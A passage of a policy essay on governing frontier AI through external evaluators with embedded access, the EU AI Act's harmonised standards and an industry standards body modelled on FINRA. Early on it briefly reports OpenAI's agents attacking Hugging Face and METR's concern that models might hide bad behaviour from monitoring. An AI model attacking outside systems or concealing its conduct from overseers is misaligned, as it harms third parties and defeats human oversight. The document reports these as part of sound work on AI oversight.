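A committee could also publish a draft for trial use before anyone has to comply with it. Developers would run the tests and record the cost, the false alarms and the cases where evaluators disagreed. Someone would have to be assigned to collect the results. When the IETF's two-year experiment with Sender ID ended, nobody was responsible for reviewing it. Developers can also decline to take part in a voluntary trial. In September, Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a British government institute for testing.

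Incidents can expose a gap in a standard much as a failed connection exposes a gap in a protocol. In 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on the finished model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A standard that required testing only before release would have missed it even if OpenAI had fully complied.

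Counting incidents is a poor way to compare companies, because a developer with better monitoring will find more of them. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected and shared incidents involving GPT-5.6 Sol, but wrote that it could become more concerned if future models showed much less bad behaviour, since they might have learned to hide it. To interpret a low count, outsiders would need to know how much the company used the model and how much of that use it monitored. Committees also should not wait for a catastrophe to find out that their test was inadequate.

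### Evaluators with access and a right to publish

AI companies hold much of the evidence that a safety test needs. Until recently, outside evaluators could see some of it only on terms that left the developer in control. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's summary of its work on GPT-5.6 Sol. By informal understanding, they checked only for confidential material, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

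In September 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI promised evaluators access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team had begun work with that access. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of the agreements in more detail.

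| Evaluator | Access | What the company can keep out of reports | What the evaluator can say about the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Employee-like | Sensitive information, through redactions | Whether Anthropic made redactions and whether findings depended on them |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | How redactions affected its conclusions |
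| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, with a handful of models and selected internal tests | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

The first major report under Anthropic's arrangement showed how much redaction can matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. The conclusions depend on that evidence, and much of it had several plausible interpretations, but readers can't assess it for themselves.

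Access did allow METR to challenge Anthropic's own account. In August, the company had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of the same report called it plausible that the speed-up exceeded two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but METR thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Without the private figures, outsiders would have had little reason to question the public statement.

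OpenAI's terms are narrower. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complains that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo Research's team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not approved in advance. If an employee tells the team something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of organisations but concludes that the programme falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

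A short delay before publication can help, because a company may need a few weeks to fix a security hole before attackers read about it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time for such fixes. But if the delay lasts until after the model's release, customers and regulators will learn of the problem too late. Transluce's ban on publishing results about internal-only models is more serious, because those models may be a company's most capable and can cause harm before any release.

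Funding is another weak point. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it but thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve the staff Transluce sends.

### What is ready to standardise

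For *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi (2025) interviewed 50 experts on AI standards, using bias in large language models as a case study. The interviewees valued the international standards bodies' reputation, procedures and wide representation, but described problems with participation, adoption, disputes over values, and the speed and complexity of technical change. Roberts and Ziosi conclude that these bodies should write standards for well-established "trailing-edge" issues and leave new "leading-edge" technical questions to specialised organisations working between regulators and companies.

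By this reasoning, a committee could standardise how developers document a model today but should wait before fixing a pass mark for deception. Cotra is similarly sceptical of talk about auditing companies' safety claims, because no settled methods exist for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. Pistillo wants standards bodies to go further and agree on a list of precursory capabilities, the simpler skills a model needs before it can do something dangerous. Developers could test for those skills earlier, but the committee would have to correctly identify which ones a model needs.

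In March 2025 NIST began a pilot project on "zero drafts" to start work on the text of standards earlier. NIST collects suggestions from anyone interested, writes as complete a draft as it can, and submits it to a standards body as a proposal. Its first topics included documentation of models and datasets, and methods for testing and evaluation.

A zero draft gives people a chance to influence the text without paying to attend years of committee meetings, and no company has to write the first version. But the standards body can still change everything, and the people who commented may not have the money to join the committee and defend the draft.

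Supporters of process standards can argue that committees needn't wait for better measurements. A process standard specifies how an organisation must work, such as who approves a release, what records it keeps and when it reports an incident. ISO and IEC published one for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, in 2023. An auditor can check whether a developer explained its risk thresholds even if nobody yet knows what the right threshold is. Ziosi and colleagues found that companies often failed to give this explanation.

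The terms for evaluators are a good candidate for a standard. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says there are no standards yet for what information embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and OpenAI told NPR much the same. The AI Evaluator Forum has made a start by publishing AEF-1, a standard on minimum operating conditions that Transluce will use to describe its pilot. A committee can require that evaluators be allowed to publish unfavourable findings and say what a company made them leave out, even if it doesn't yet know how to measure deception.

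Under a process standard, a developer could hold every required meeting, keep perfect records of a useless test, and release a dangerous model in full compliance. Detailed records would still help researchers learn which tests had missed a problem, if the standard required developers to share those records.

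## The European standards for the AI Act

The first European standard written for the EU's AI Act is a process standard of this kind. It sets requirements for AI providers' quality management systems. CEN and CENELEC published it in July 2026, more than three years after the European Commission asked for it. Most of the other standards the Commission requested were still unfinished that October, and the EU had already postponed the duties they were supposed to support.

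### From request to presumption

Since 1985, EU product-safety laws have generally set essential requirements and left the technical detail to harmonised standards. The AI Act does the same for high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or helps run a power grid. Article 9, for example, requires a provider to manage its system's risks, but the provider still has to work out which tests and records will satisfy a regulator.

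The Commission first issues a standardisation request that lists the legal requirements to cover and sets a deadline. Working groups in JTC 21 draft the text. National standards bodies then comment and vote on it in the public enquiry. The committee normally revises the draft in response, and the national bodies vote again, with weighted votes, in what CEN and CENELEC call the formal vote. After publication, the Commission checks the standard against the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal of the European Union.

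The standard has no special legal effect until the European Commission cites it. After that, authorities must presume that a system built to the standard meets the requirements the standard covers. The Commission explains in its published answers on AI standards that this presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof to the authorities, who must show that the system does not comply. A provider can still ignore the standard and demonstrate compliance another way.

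A weak standard can therefore be worse than none. Suppose a standard lets a provider check a recruitment tool for bias with only 200 sample applications. Without the standard, the provider would have to convince a regulator that 200 was enough, but if the Commission had cited the standard, the regulator would have to prove that the tool broke the law anyway.

The European Commission asked for standards in ten areas: risk management, data quality, logging, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment (the procedure for checking a system against the Act). It does not write the standards itself. In its 2026 reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission accepted responsibility for monitoring the work closely and assessing the results, but not for the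 technical content. Seven of its officials were registered as observers in JTC 21, where they could explain the Act and point out problems but could not vote.

About a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025. They found problems with the level of detail in the requirements and with how the standards fitted together. Their checklist calls for tests that others can reproduce and wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices. A standard that let each developer invent its own test should fail on both points.

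The Commission had also considered using ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, for quality management. It decided against this because ISO and IEC understood risk as risk to the organisation, while the Act is concerned with risk to people's health, safety and rights. In *Bias baked in*, a January 2025 investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, an expert who sat on both the European and the international committees says that American technology companies had pushed hard for ISO/IEC 42001. According to the expert, its definition of risk would have let a company weigh harm to people's rights against its own profits. JTC 21 eventually agreed to go through the text line by line and depart from it where necessary. The resulting standard was better suited to the Act, but the argument delayed the work by more than a year.

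### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The standards now in preparation cover high-risk systems, not the separate duties that the Act places on developers of general-purpose models, including frontier models. Harmonised standards could give those developers a presumption of conformity too, but the Commission had not requested any by October 2026, according to the European Parliament research service's briefing *AI Act* (2025), updated that month. Developers have relied instead on a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025.

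Independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, chaired the groups that drafted the code. The Commission received 430 submissions at the start, and almost 1,000 organisations and individuals asked to take part. The chairs published three drafts, collected written comments on each and decided what to change. Participants did not vote and could not appeal if the chairs rejected their objections. Corporate Europe Observatory complained that model providers also had their own workshops with the chairs, without other participants.

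Civil-society groups protested when the third draft of the code moved large-scale illegal discrimination from the risks every signatory had to assess to an optional list. Discrimination also stayed off the mandatory list in the final code, which has four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control over a model.

Companies could object more simply by not signing the code. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Both must still obey the Act, which the Commission has been able to enforce against model providers since August 2026. Signatories can use the code to help show that they comply, but they get no presumption of conformity.

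The code took about nine months to draft, and anyone could read each version. JTC 21 has been much slower and keeps its working drafts confidential, but its rules give national bodies a vote and require the committee to deal with their comments. The code's chairs could settle disputes quickly because nobody could outvote them, but how well this worked depended on their judgement and their ability to resist pressure from the companies whose signatures they needed.

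### Who sits in JTC 21

Experts join JTC 21 through their national standards bodies. CEN and CENELEC do not publish the experts' names, and under the code of conduct, participants are not to reveal other participants' identities or employers. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore searched LinkedIn and other public sources for people who claimed to be involved, and found 143.

Of these, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55% of the sample. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil-society groups. Nearly a quarter of the company representatives worked for American corporations. Microsoft and IBM each had four current employees in the sample, as many as Huawei, while most European companies had one.

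The Commission put the total at more than 200 experts, so the search probably missed over a quarter of them. Corporate Europe Observatory could not confirm every person's membership. It saw no reason to think that self-reporting had biased the sample, but consultants have a commercial reason to advertise this work on LinkedIn, so they may be overrepresented.

JTC 21's own survey had a different result. The Commission told the Ombudsman that civil-society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. It gave no response rate, and the results are on a platform the public cannot access. The two findings may conflict less than they seem to. If the 24 consultants in Corporate Europe Observatory's sample had described themselves as independents, the share of experts who were not from companies would have risen from 45% to 62%. The share who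 represent companies therefore depends heavily on who pays the consultants, which they do not have to disclose publicly.

Neither figure covers the national committees that decide how countries vote. The evidence of industry's influence is stronger there, because some national bodies publish lists of their members. Corporate Europe Observatory found that 30 of the Dutch committee's 52 members came from industry, and that only two of the British committee's 89 members came from civil society. Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations. A delegation leader has to present the position agreed at home, but can influence how the committee reaches it. One expert recalled hearing people from seven countries voice very similar opinions in a meeting, then learning that they all had the same line manager.

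Four organisations receive EU money to represent small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment in standards work. The consumer body, ANEC, gets an average of €1.37 million a year for all its work on standards, and the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) gets €366,000. The four organisations can argue and comment but not vote, so their influence depends on persuading people in the working groups before a draft reaches the national bodies. They do have some influence there, since the small-business organisation leads the working group that wrote the quality management standard.

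### The complaint to the Ombudsman

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, that the Commission was not making the process open and accountable. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, have consultants name their clients, release minutes and working documents, and improve the balance of interests.

The European Commission (2025) declined to share membership lists and minutes, citing data protection and copyright, and suggested that interested people join their national body to get access. In a later reply, it said it had no record of the experts' employers, because the committee's platform listed only the national body that had appointed each expert.

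The Commission also argued that a 2024 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice did not extend to drafts, agendas or minutes. The Court had ruled that the public must have access to harmonised standards that form part of EU law, and the Commission said a standard becomes part of EU law only once the Commission cites the finished version. It added that releasing the documents would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests.

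The Commission's reading of the ruling is plausible. In an April 2026 letter (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, 2026), Anjinho acknowledged that the Court had not decided whether the public interest might also require access to such papers. But under the Commission's reading, people gain a right to see the text only when it is too late to change it, although they can comment on a draft during the public enquiry.

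Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability in the adoption* (2026), she found no maladministration, because the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies to account and would review the substance of each standard before approving it. She still encouraged the Commission to press those bodies for more transparency and made several suggestions.

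Her suggestions are not binding, and they are addressed to the Commission rather than to CEN and CENELEC. But the Commission has some leverage over the two organisations. Its request already requires them to report every six months on how they have involved small companies and societal groups. The Commission could also ask them to name the experts' employers and clients, either in a future request or as a condition of a grant.

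### The October 2025 measures

The Commission wanted the standards by April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline, so the Commission amended its request to give them until August, which they also missed. The high-risk rules were due to start applying in August 2026, and companies needed time before then to adapt their products.

On 30 September the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC, which supervise the committees, stopped JTC 21 from starting projects unrelated to the Commission's request. At a meeting on 14–16 October, they also asked JTC 21 to have a small group of already active experts finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive each draft for information and final comments. If the national bodies approved a draft at the public enquiry, CEN and CENELEC could publish it without the formal vote.

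ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) records that some experts in the working groups had "expressed concerns" and that the chair had worked with the group and project leaders on an implementation plan that took those concerns into account. The newsletter does not include the experts' arguments or what the chair changed in response, so readers cannot tell whether the plan met the objections.

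In their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, CEN and CENELEC defended the decision as exceptional and temporary, and said they had consulted the four EU-funded organisations. They said the working groups would still see every draft and the enquiry would remain open to national members and stakeholders. They argued that they had to balance inclusiveness against the urgent need for standards, which they hoped to have ready by the last quarter of 2026.

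Giving the drafting to a small group may not have changed much. An officer on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people followed the work and at most five wrote the standards. Handing a stalled draft to a few competent editors is also a normal way to finish a document. But a working group has much less leverage over a nearly finished text than over one it writes together, where it can refuse to move on until it has dealt with an objection. The change would hurt organisations without votes most, because the working groups are where they have the best chance of influencing a standard.

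Skipping the formal vote had a more serious consequence, because CEN and CENELEC said they would then address comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard. Suppose a consumer group points out during the enquiry that a required accuracy test leaves out elderly users. Under the usual procedure, the committee can correct the test before the formal vote. Under the October measures, if enough national bodies have voted yes, CEN and CENELEC can publish the faulty test and correct it later. A national body that supports the standard but wants one correction has to either vote no or accept the fault for now.

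The measures therefore make the Commission's assessment more important. The Commission could decline to cite a standard with a known fault, but companies waiting for guidance would put it under the same pressure that led CEN and CENELEC to shorten the procedure.

### One standard, and later deadlines

The working group agreed unanimously on the text of the quality management standard, EN 18286, on 14 October 2025, the day the boards' meeting opened. The public enquiry ran until 22 January 2026. Organisations other than the national bodies can also comment during an enquiry. Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, counts 17 with partner or liaison status in JTC 21, including ETUC and the European network of equality bodies.

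CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July, and the Commission's decision to cite it took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). CEN-CENELEC's publication announcement, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), doesn't report the result of the national vote, how many countries opposed the standard, or whether CEN and CENELEC held a formal vote. The dates don't show whether they held one, because the almost six months between the enquiry and adoption would have been long enough to revise the text and vote again.

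ANEC, a consumer body, welcomed the standard. It says in CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) that its experts contributed from the beginning and argued for clear requirements that would strengthen consumer protection. Its support is some evidence that industry did not simply dictate the text.

However, EN 18286 covers only Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. A recruitment company that follows it is presumed to have adequate procedures for matters such as testing and record-keeping. The company still has to show that its software is accurate enough, that its training data are suitable and that a person can oversee the results. The standards that would help it do so were still in development on 21 October 2026, according to the European Parliament's research service. The cybersecurity standard,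 CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026), for instance, was still a draft that summer.

By then the EU had postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. It did so through the Digital Omnibus on AI, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which it adopted in July 2026. Legislators cited the late standards and the slow appointment of national authorities as reasons. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first of those duties would have applied.

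| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| AI for listed uses, such as hiring, education and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The postponement spares companies from complying before anyone has explained how. But people who apply for jobs or loans will wait up to 16 months longer for the Act's protection, and for some systems the delay may last indefinitely. A provider that has lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the new date can generally keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. The later date gives companies more time to bring systems to market under this exemption.

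Companies may also have learned that a late standard can delay the law. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected large technology companies of deliberately slowing JTC 21 so that the work would stay with ISO and IEC. They offered no proof, and translating rights such as non-discrimination into technical tests is hard enough to explain a lot of delay. Still, companies that disliked the high-risk rules had little reason to hurry.

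### Refusal, objection and common specifications

The Commission's strongest protection against a weak standard is its power to refuse to cite it. CEN and CENELEC can still sell an uncited standard, but a company that follows it gets no presumption of conformity. The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 suggests that the threat of refusal can influence a committee before it has finished writing. Companies wanted a standard with legal effect, so JTC 21 had less reason to adopt a text that the Commission considered unsuitable.

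If the Commission refuses a standard, though, it has to wait for another version, because it can tell CEN and CENELEC what is wrong but cannot rewrite the technical content itself. Rejecting a mediocre standard becomes harder the longer companies have been waiting for one.

If the Commission is too lenient, a member state or the European Parliament can make a formal objection under Article 11 of Regulation 1025/2012, the EU's general law on standards. The objector must explain in detail why the standard does not fully meet the legal requirements, and can object before or after the standard is cited. If the Commission has already cited the standard, it then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

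The right to object lets elected politicians and national governments challenge the substance of a standard, which ANSI's appeals boards do not consider. But a charity or a person harmed by an AI system has to persuade a government or the Parliament to object. The Commission rules on the objection, even when that means reconsidering its own decision to cite the standard.

Article 41 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets the Commission write "common specifications", which give the same presumption of conformity as a cited standard. The Commission can use this power if the standards bodies refuse its request, miss the deadline, or produce standards that depart from the request or don't deal adequately with fundamental rights. It can do so only if no suitable standard has already been cited or is expected within a reasonable time. Representatives of the member states vote on the text. A provider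 that doesn't follow the specifications has to justify its own solution as at least equivalent.

The prospect of common specifications could act as an outside deadline that makes a committee settle its disputes, but the Commission did not use it that way. CEN and CENELEC had already missed two deadlines when the Commission told the Ombudsman in February 2026 that it was not planning common specifications "at this stage". It preferred to support JTC 21, valued the consensus of industry and society, and thought guidance might fill the gaps. It would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. Common specifications thus became mainly a remedy for weak standards, although most of the standards did not exist at the time.

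The Commission had reason to be cautious about writing its own specifications. Its review had found the experts' drafts inadequate, and detailed technical rules that it wrote in a hurry might have been no better. It could still have drafted specifications for the two or three most important requirements and told JTC 21 when it would adopt them. Instead, the Commission and legislators gave companies more time, and JTC 21 faced no competing text.

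The Commission is further from being able to issue common specifications for frontier models. Article 41 covers the duties of general-purpose model providers, but the Commission must first request a standard from CEN and CENELEC, and they must refuse the request or fail to deliver an adequate standard. As of October 2026, the Commission had not made a request. If developers stopped following the code of practice, it could still enforce the Act against them case by case, but it could not issue common specifications until those conditions were met.

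## The proposed American standards body for frontier AI

The United States has no equivalent of the European Commission's request for AI standards. The most developed plan for an American safety standards body comes from three AI developers, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. They modelled their planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI on the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. A government agency supervises that organisation, but no agency would supervise the Authority.

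### How FINRA regulates brokers

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a self-regulatory organisation, a private body that an industry funds to set and enforce rules for its own members. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency responsible for financial markets, supervises it. *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) describes how the two divide the work.

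Every brokerage firm must belong to FINRA to trade securities, and more than 3,000 do. A firm that dislikes a new rule can't resign and keep trading, unlike the advertisers who left the Do Not Track group and kept tracking people. FINRA's $1.3 billion budget comes from industry fees and is almost as large as the SEC's.

FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry, according to *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026). Public governors may not have a material business relationship with a member firm. The SEC began requiring public seats after a 1994 scandal involving dealers on the Nasdaq market, whom FINRA's predecessor was supposed to police. Researchers noticed that the dealers avoided quoting many popular stocks in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more.

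When FINRA wants to change a rule, such as the one on how brokers supervise their staff, it submits the text to the SEC. The SEC takes public comments and decides whether to approve the change, often within a few months. A minor change takes effect immediately, but the SEC has 60 days to reverse it. The SEC can also add to FINRA's rules or delete them on its own initiative.

FINRA inspects its members and can fine them, suspend them or bar them from the business. A broker who disagrees can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

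### From a law student's article to a draft executive order

Thomas, then a student at Harvard Law School, proposed a version of FINRA for AI in April 2026. An AI developer that spends longer on safety testing releases its models later and loses customers to less careful rivals. Anthropic had recently dropped a safety guarantee for new models, saying that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". Thomas argued that if every frontier developer had to follow the same rules, none would lose business by following them. He wanted Congress to create a supervising agency and turn the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association, into the self-regulatory organisation.

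In June, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a framework for federal AI governance. Google's framework adopted the FINRA structure. The companies had recent reasons to want predictable rules. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced the company to disable it, and the White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. The government lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations.

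Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, brought the idea to a much wider audience on 14 July. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he expected machines with all of the brain's cognitive abilities within a few years and called for a new American standards body. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) sets out the details. At first, developers would voluntarily submit models for testing at least 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, the government could require them for any model distributed in the United States. The industry would fund the body, and the board would include independent technical experts and people from the open-source community.

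Hassabis also wanted the body to be able to coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). That power is much more drastic than setting a test, and harder to reconcile with antitrust law.

Within days, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop, with the SEC as supervisor. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed Hassabis's idea, as did David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who usually opposes technology regulation. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman both called it thoughtful.

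An executive order did not get past the draft stage. Stan attributes this to a lack of support within the administration, and 李 to public opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Zuckerberg reportedly advised President Trump against an industry standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*), so both explanations could be true. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved.

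### The plan without a supervisor

The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies were discussing a joint body before 12 September, when Anthropic's Dario Amodei publicly urged developers to coordinate on testing and auditing. OpenAI confirmed the talks three days later. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the companies were going ahead without government oversight.

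The White House accord of 29 September created a possible rival to the Authority. The Authority's three founders signed it, as did Meta, Nvidia and Musk's company. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish safety standards. This gives Meta and Nvidia, whose leaders had resisted a new regulator, a place in these meetings, though they don't yet have one in the Authority. It is unclear how the two efforts will relate to each other.

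Trump expected the companies to be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). But the accord's text leaves room for the government to turn its steps into law later, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

On 3 December the administration's AI task force met the signatories and agreed on some dates. Stan reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former chairman of the SEC, chairs the task force. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that each company is to have minimum internal standards for its safety controls by 31 January 2027. The companies could meet that deadline with six different sets of standards. The Authority does not appear to have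 launched by early December.

### What the Authority would do

According to 李's summary of The Information's reporting, the fullest public account of the plan, the Authority would spell out how developers should carry out their voluntary commitments. It would also support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting safety and security incidents, certify independent auditors, and write the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation.

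The last of these jobs would give the founders considerable power over their rivals. They could set the threshold just below a competitor's next model, making the competitor pay for tests it had no part in designing, or set it high enough to exempt some of their own models. For this reason, Thomas would give the decision to the public supervisor. He suggests starting with any developer that maintains a model trained with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, then replacing that figure with a test of what models can do.

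The membership rules are also undecided. The planners don't expect to include Meta or many developers of open models in the first round of evaluations, though the standards could cover them later if their models reached the threshold. Developers outside the Authority could then face early rules that already suited the companies inside it.

The planners had also not settled who would lead the organisation. They had discussed Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser, among others. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded the evaluator METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing office, and sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. The planners had not approached everyone on the list. Barnes and Christiano would both bring rare expertise, but Barnes could end up helping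 to set the qualifications for auditors while METR works as an auditor. Christiano's seat on the foundation's board would probably disqualify him as a public governor under FINRA's definition, although an adviser would not have to meet it.

The reports do not explain how the Authority would punish a developer that broke its rules, how many board seats the founders would hold, or where a developer could appeal. They also do not mention any right of appeal for outsiders who think a standard is too weak. Outsiders who think a proposed FINRA rule is too weak can at least send their objections to the SEC before it approves the rule.

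### Overlap with CAISI

The planners also disagree about whether the Authority should test models itself. CAISI, founded in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and renamed in 2025, already does some of this work. Some members of the working group doubt it has the resources to keep up with frontier models and want to add more tests to its programme. They haven't decided how to divide the work.

The administration replaced Colin Burns, its first choice to direct CAISI, because he had worked for Anthropic. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, and the head of NIST took over temporarily. Kahn reports that some people believed CAISI had lost influence in fights within the administration over who should lead on AI.

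Developers also decide what CAISI and other evaluators can see. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, write that companies grant access one release at a time, under confidentiality agreements. An agency that depends on such access would find it hard to check the Authority's work if a developer were reluctant to grant it.

Thomas would split CAISI so that its testers form the core of a new supervisor within the Commerce Department, while its staff working on standards and international cooperation stay at NIST. The supervisor could reject a weak rule from the industry body and test models itself. Under the September plan, by contrast, CAISI would have no power over the Authority.

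### What remains of FINRA without the SEC

| Feature | At FINRA | Without a public supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for brokers | Voluntary, so a developer can refuse to join or leave |
| Board | Public governors outnumber industry governors | Possible if the founders choose it and keep it |
| New rules | Public comment, then SEC approval | Public comment is possible, but no agency can reject or rewrite a rule |
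| Discipline | Fines, suspensions and bars | Penalties that members accept by contract, and expulsion |
| Appeals | FINRA, then the SEC, then federal court | An internal panel or private arbitrator, with courts mainly for contract and antitrust claims |
| Funding | Industry fees | Industry fees, which a member can stop paying if it leaves |

The founders could still write a public majority and a fair appeals procedure into the Authority's rules, but they couldn't reproduce the threat that makes FINRA's discipline work, which is that an expelled broker has to stop trading. An AI developer expelled from the Authority could keep selling its models unless its customers or insurers insisted on membership.

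The Authority's rules might still acquire some legal weight through California's transparency law, negligence suits or federal purchasing.

Without a supervisor, the founders would also have less reason to keep improving the standards. Thomas expects that a self-regulatory organisation under no pressure would write one set of rules that meets its legal obligations and then stop. He wants a supervisor that can request a rule on a particular subject by a deadline and impose its own if the response is inadequate. Developers would then hurry to write a rule themselves to avoid the government's. The Authority's founders would face no such deadline, and no statute would set a minimum for their first set of rules.

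### Speed, expertise and political independence

Supporters of industry self-regulation think government agencies can't keep up with AI. Thomas estimates that an experienced AI engineer costs roughly $1 million a year, which is more than Congress lets ordinary civil servants earn. An industry-funded body could pay market salaries and borrow staff from the laboratories to help write its tests. It could also change a test as soon as models could beat it, whereas JTC 21 took years to finish a single standard.

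Thomas concedes that Congress could give a regulator the same advantages by exempting it from pay limits and funding it with industry fees. But he argues that Congress has never done so, though it has repeatedly given these advantages to self-regulatory organisations in finance, electricity and horse racing.

A private board could also be harder for politicians to control. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president has been able to dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, so Thomas relies on the private board for independence. Its members would serve terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, also prefers independent standard-setting and auditing to a regulator under White House control.

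These arguments make a stronger case for a private body with a public supervisor than for one without. In his April article, Thomas explicitly argued against voluntary self-regulation, and he criticised the Frontier Model Forum for lacking compulsory membership and government oversight. The business leaders who praised Hassabis's proposal in July were also responding to a plan that could eventually become mandatory. Yoshua Bengio wanted a clear and precise route to making it mandatory, and independent audits of whether companies met the standards. The September plan might be a first step towards mandatory standards, but no government has committed to taking the next step.

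### Capture and barriers to entry

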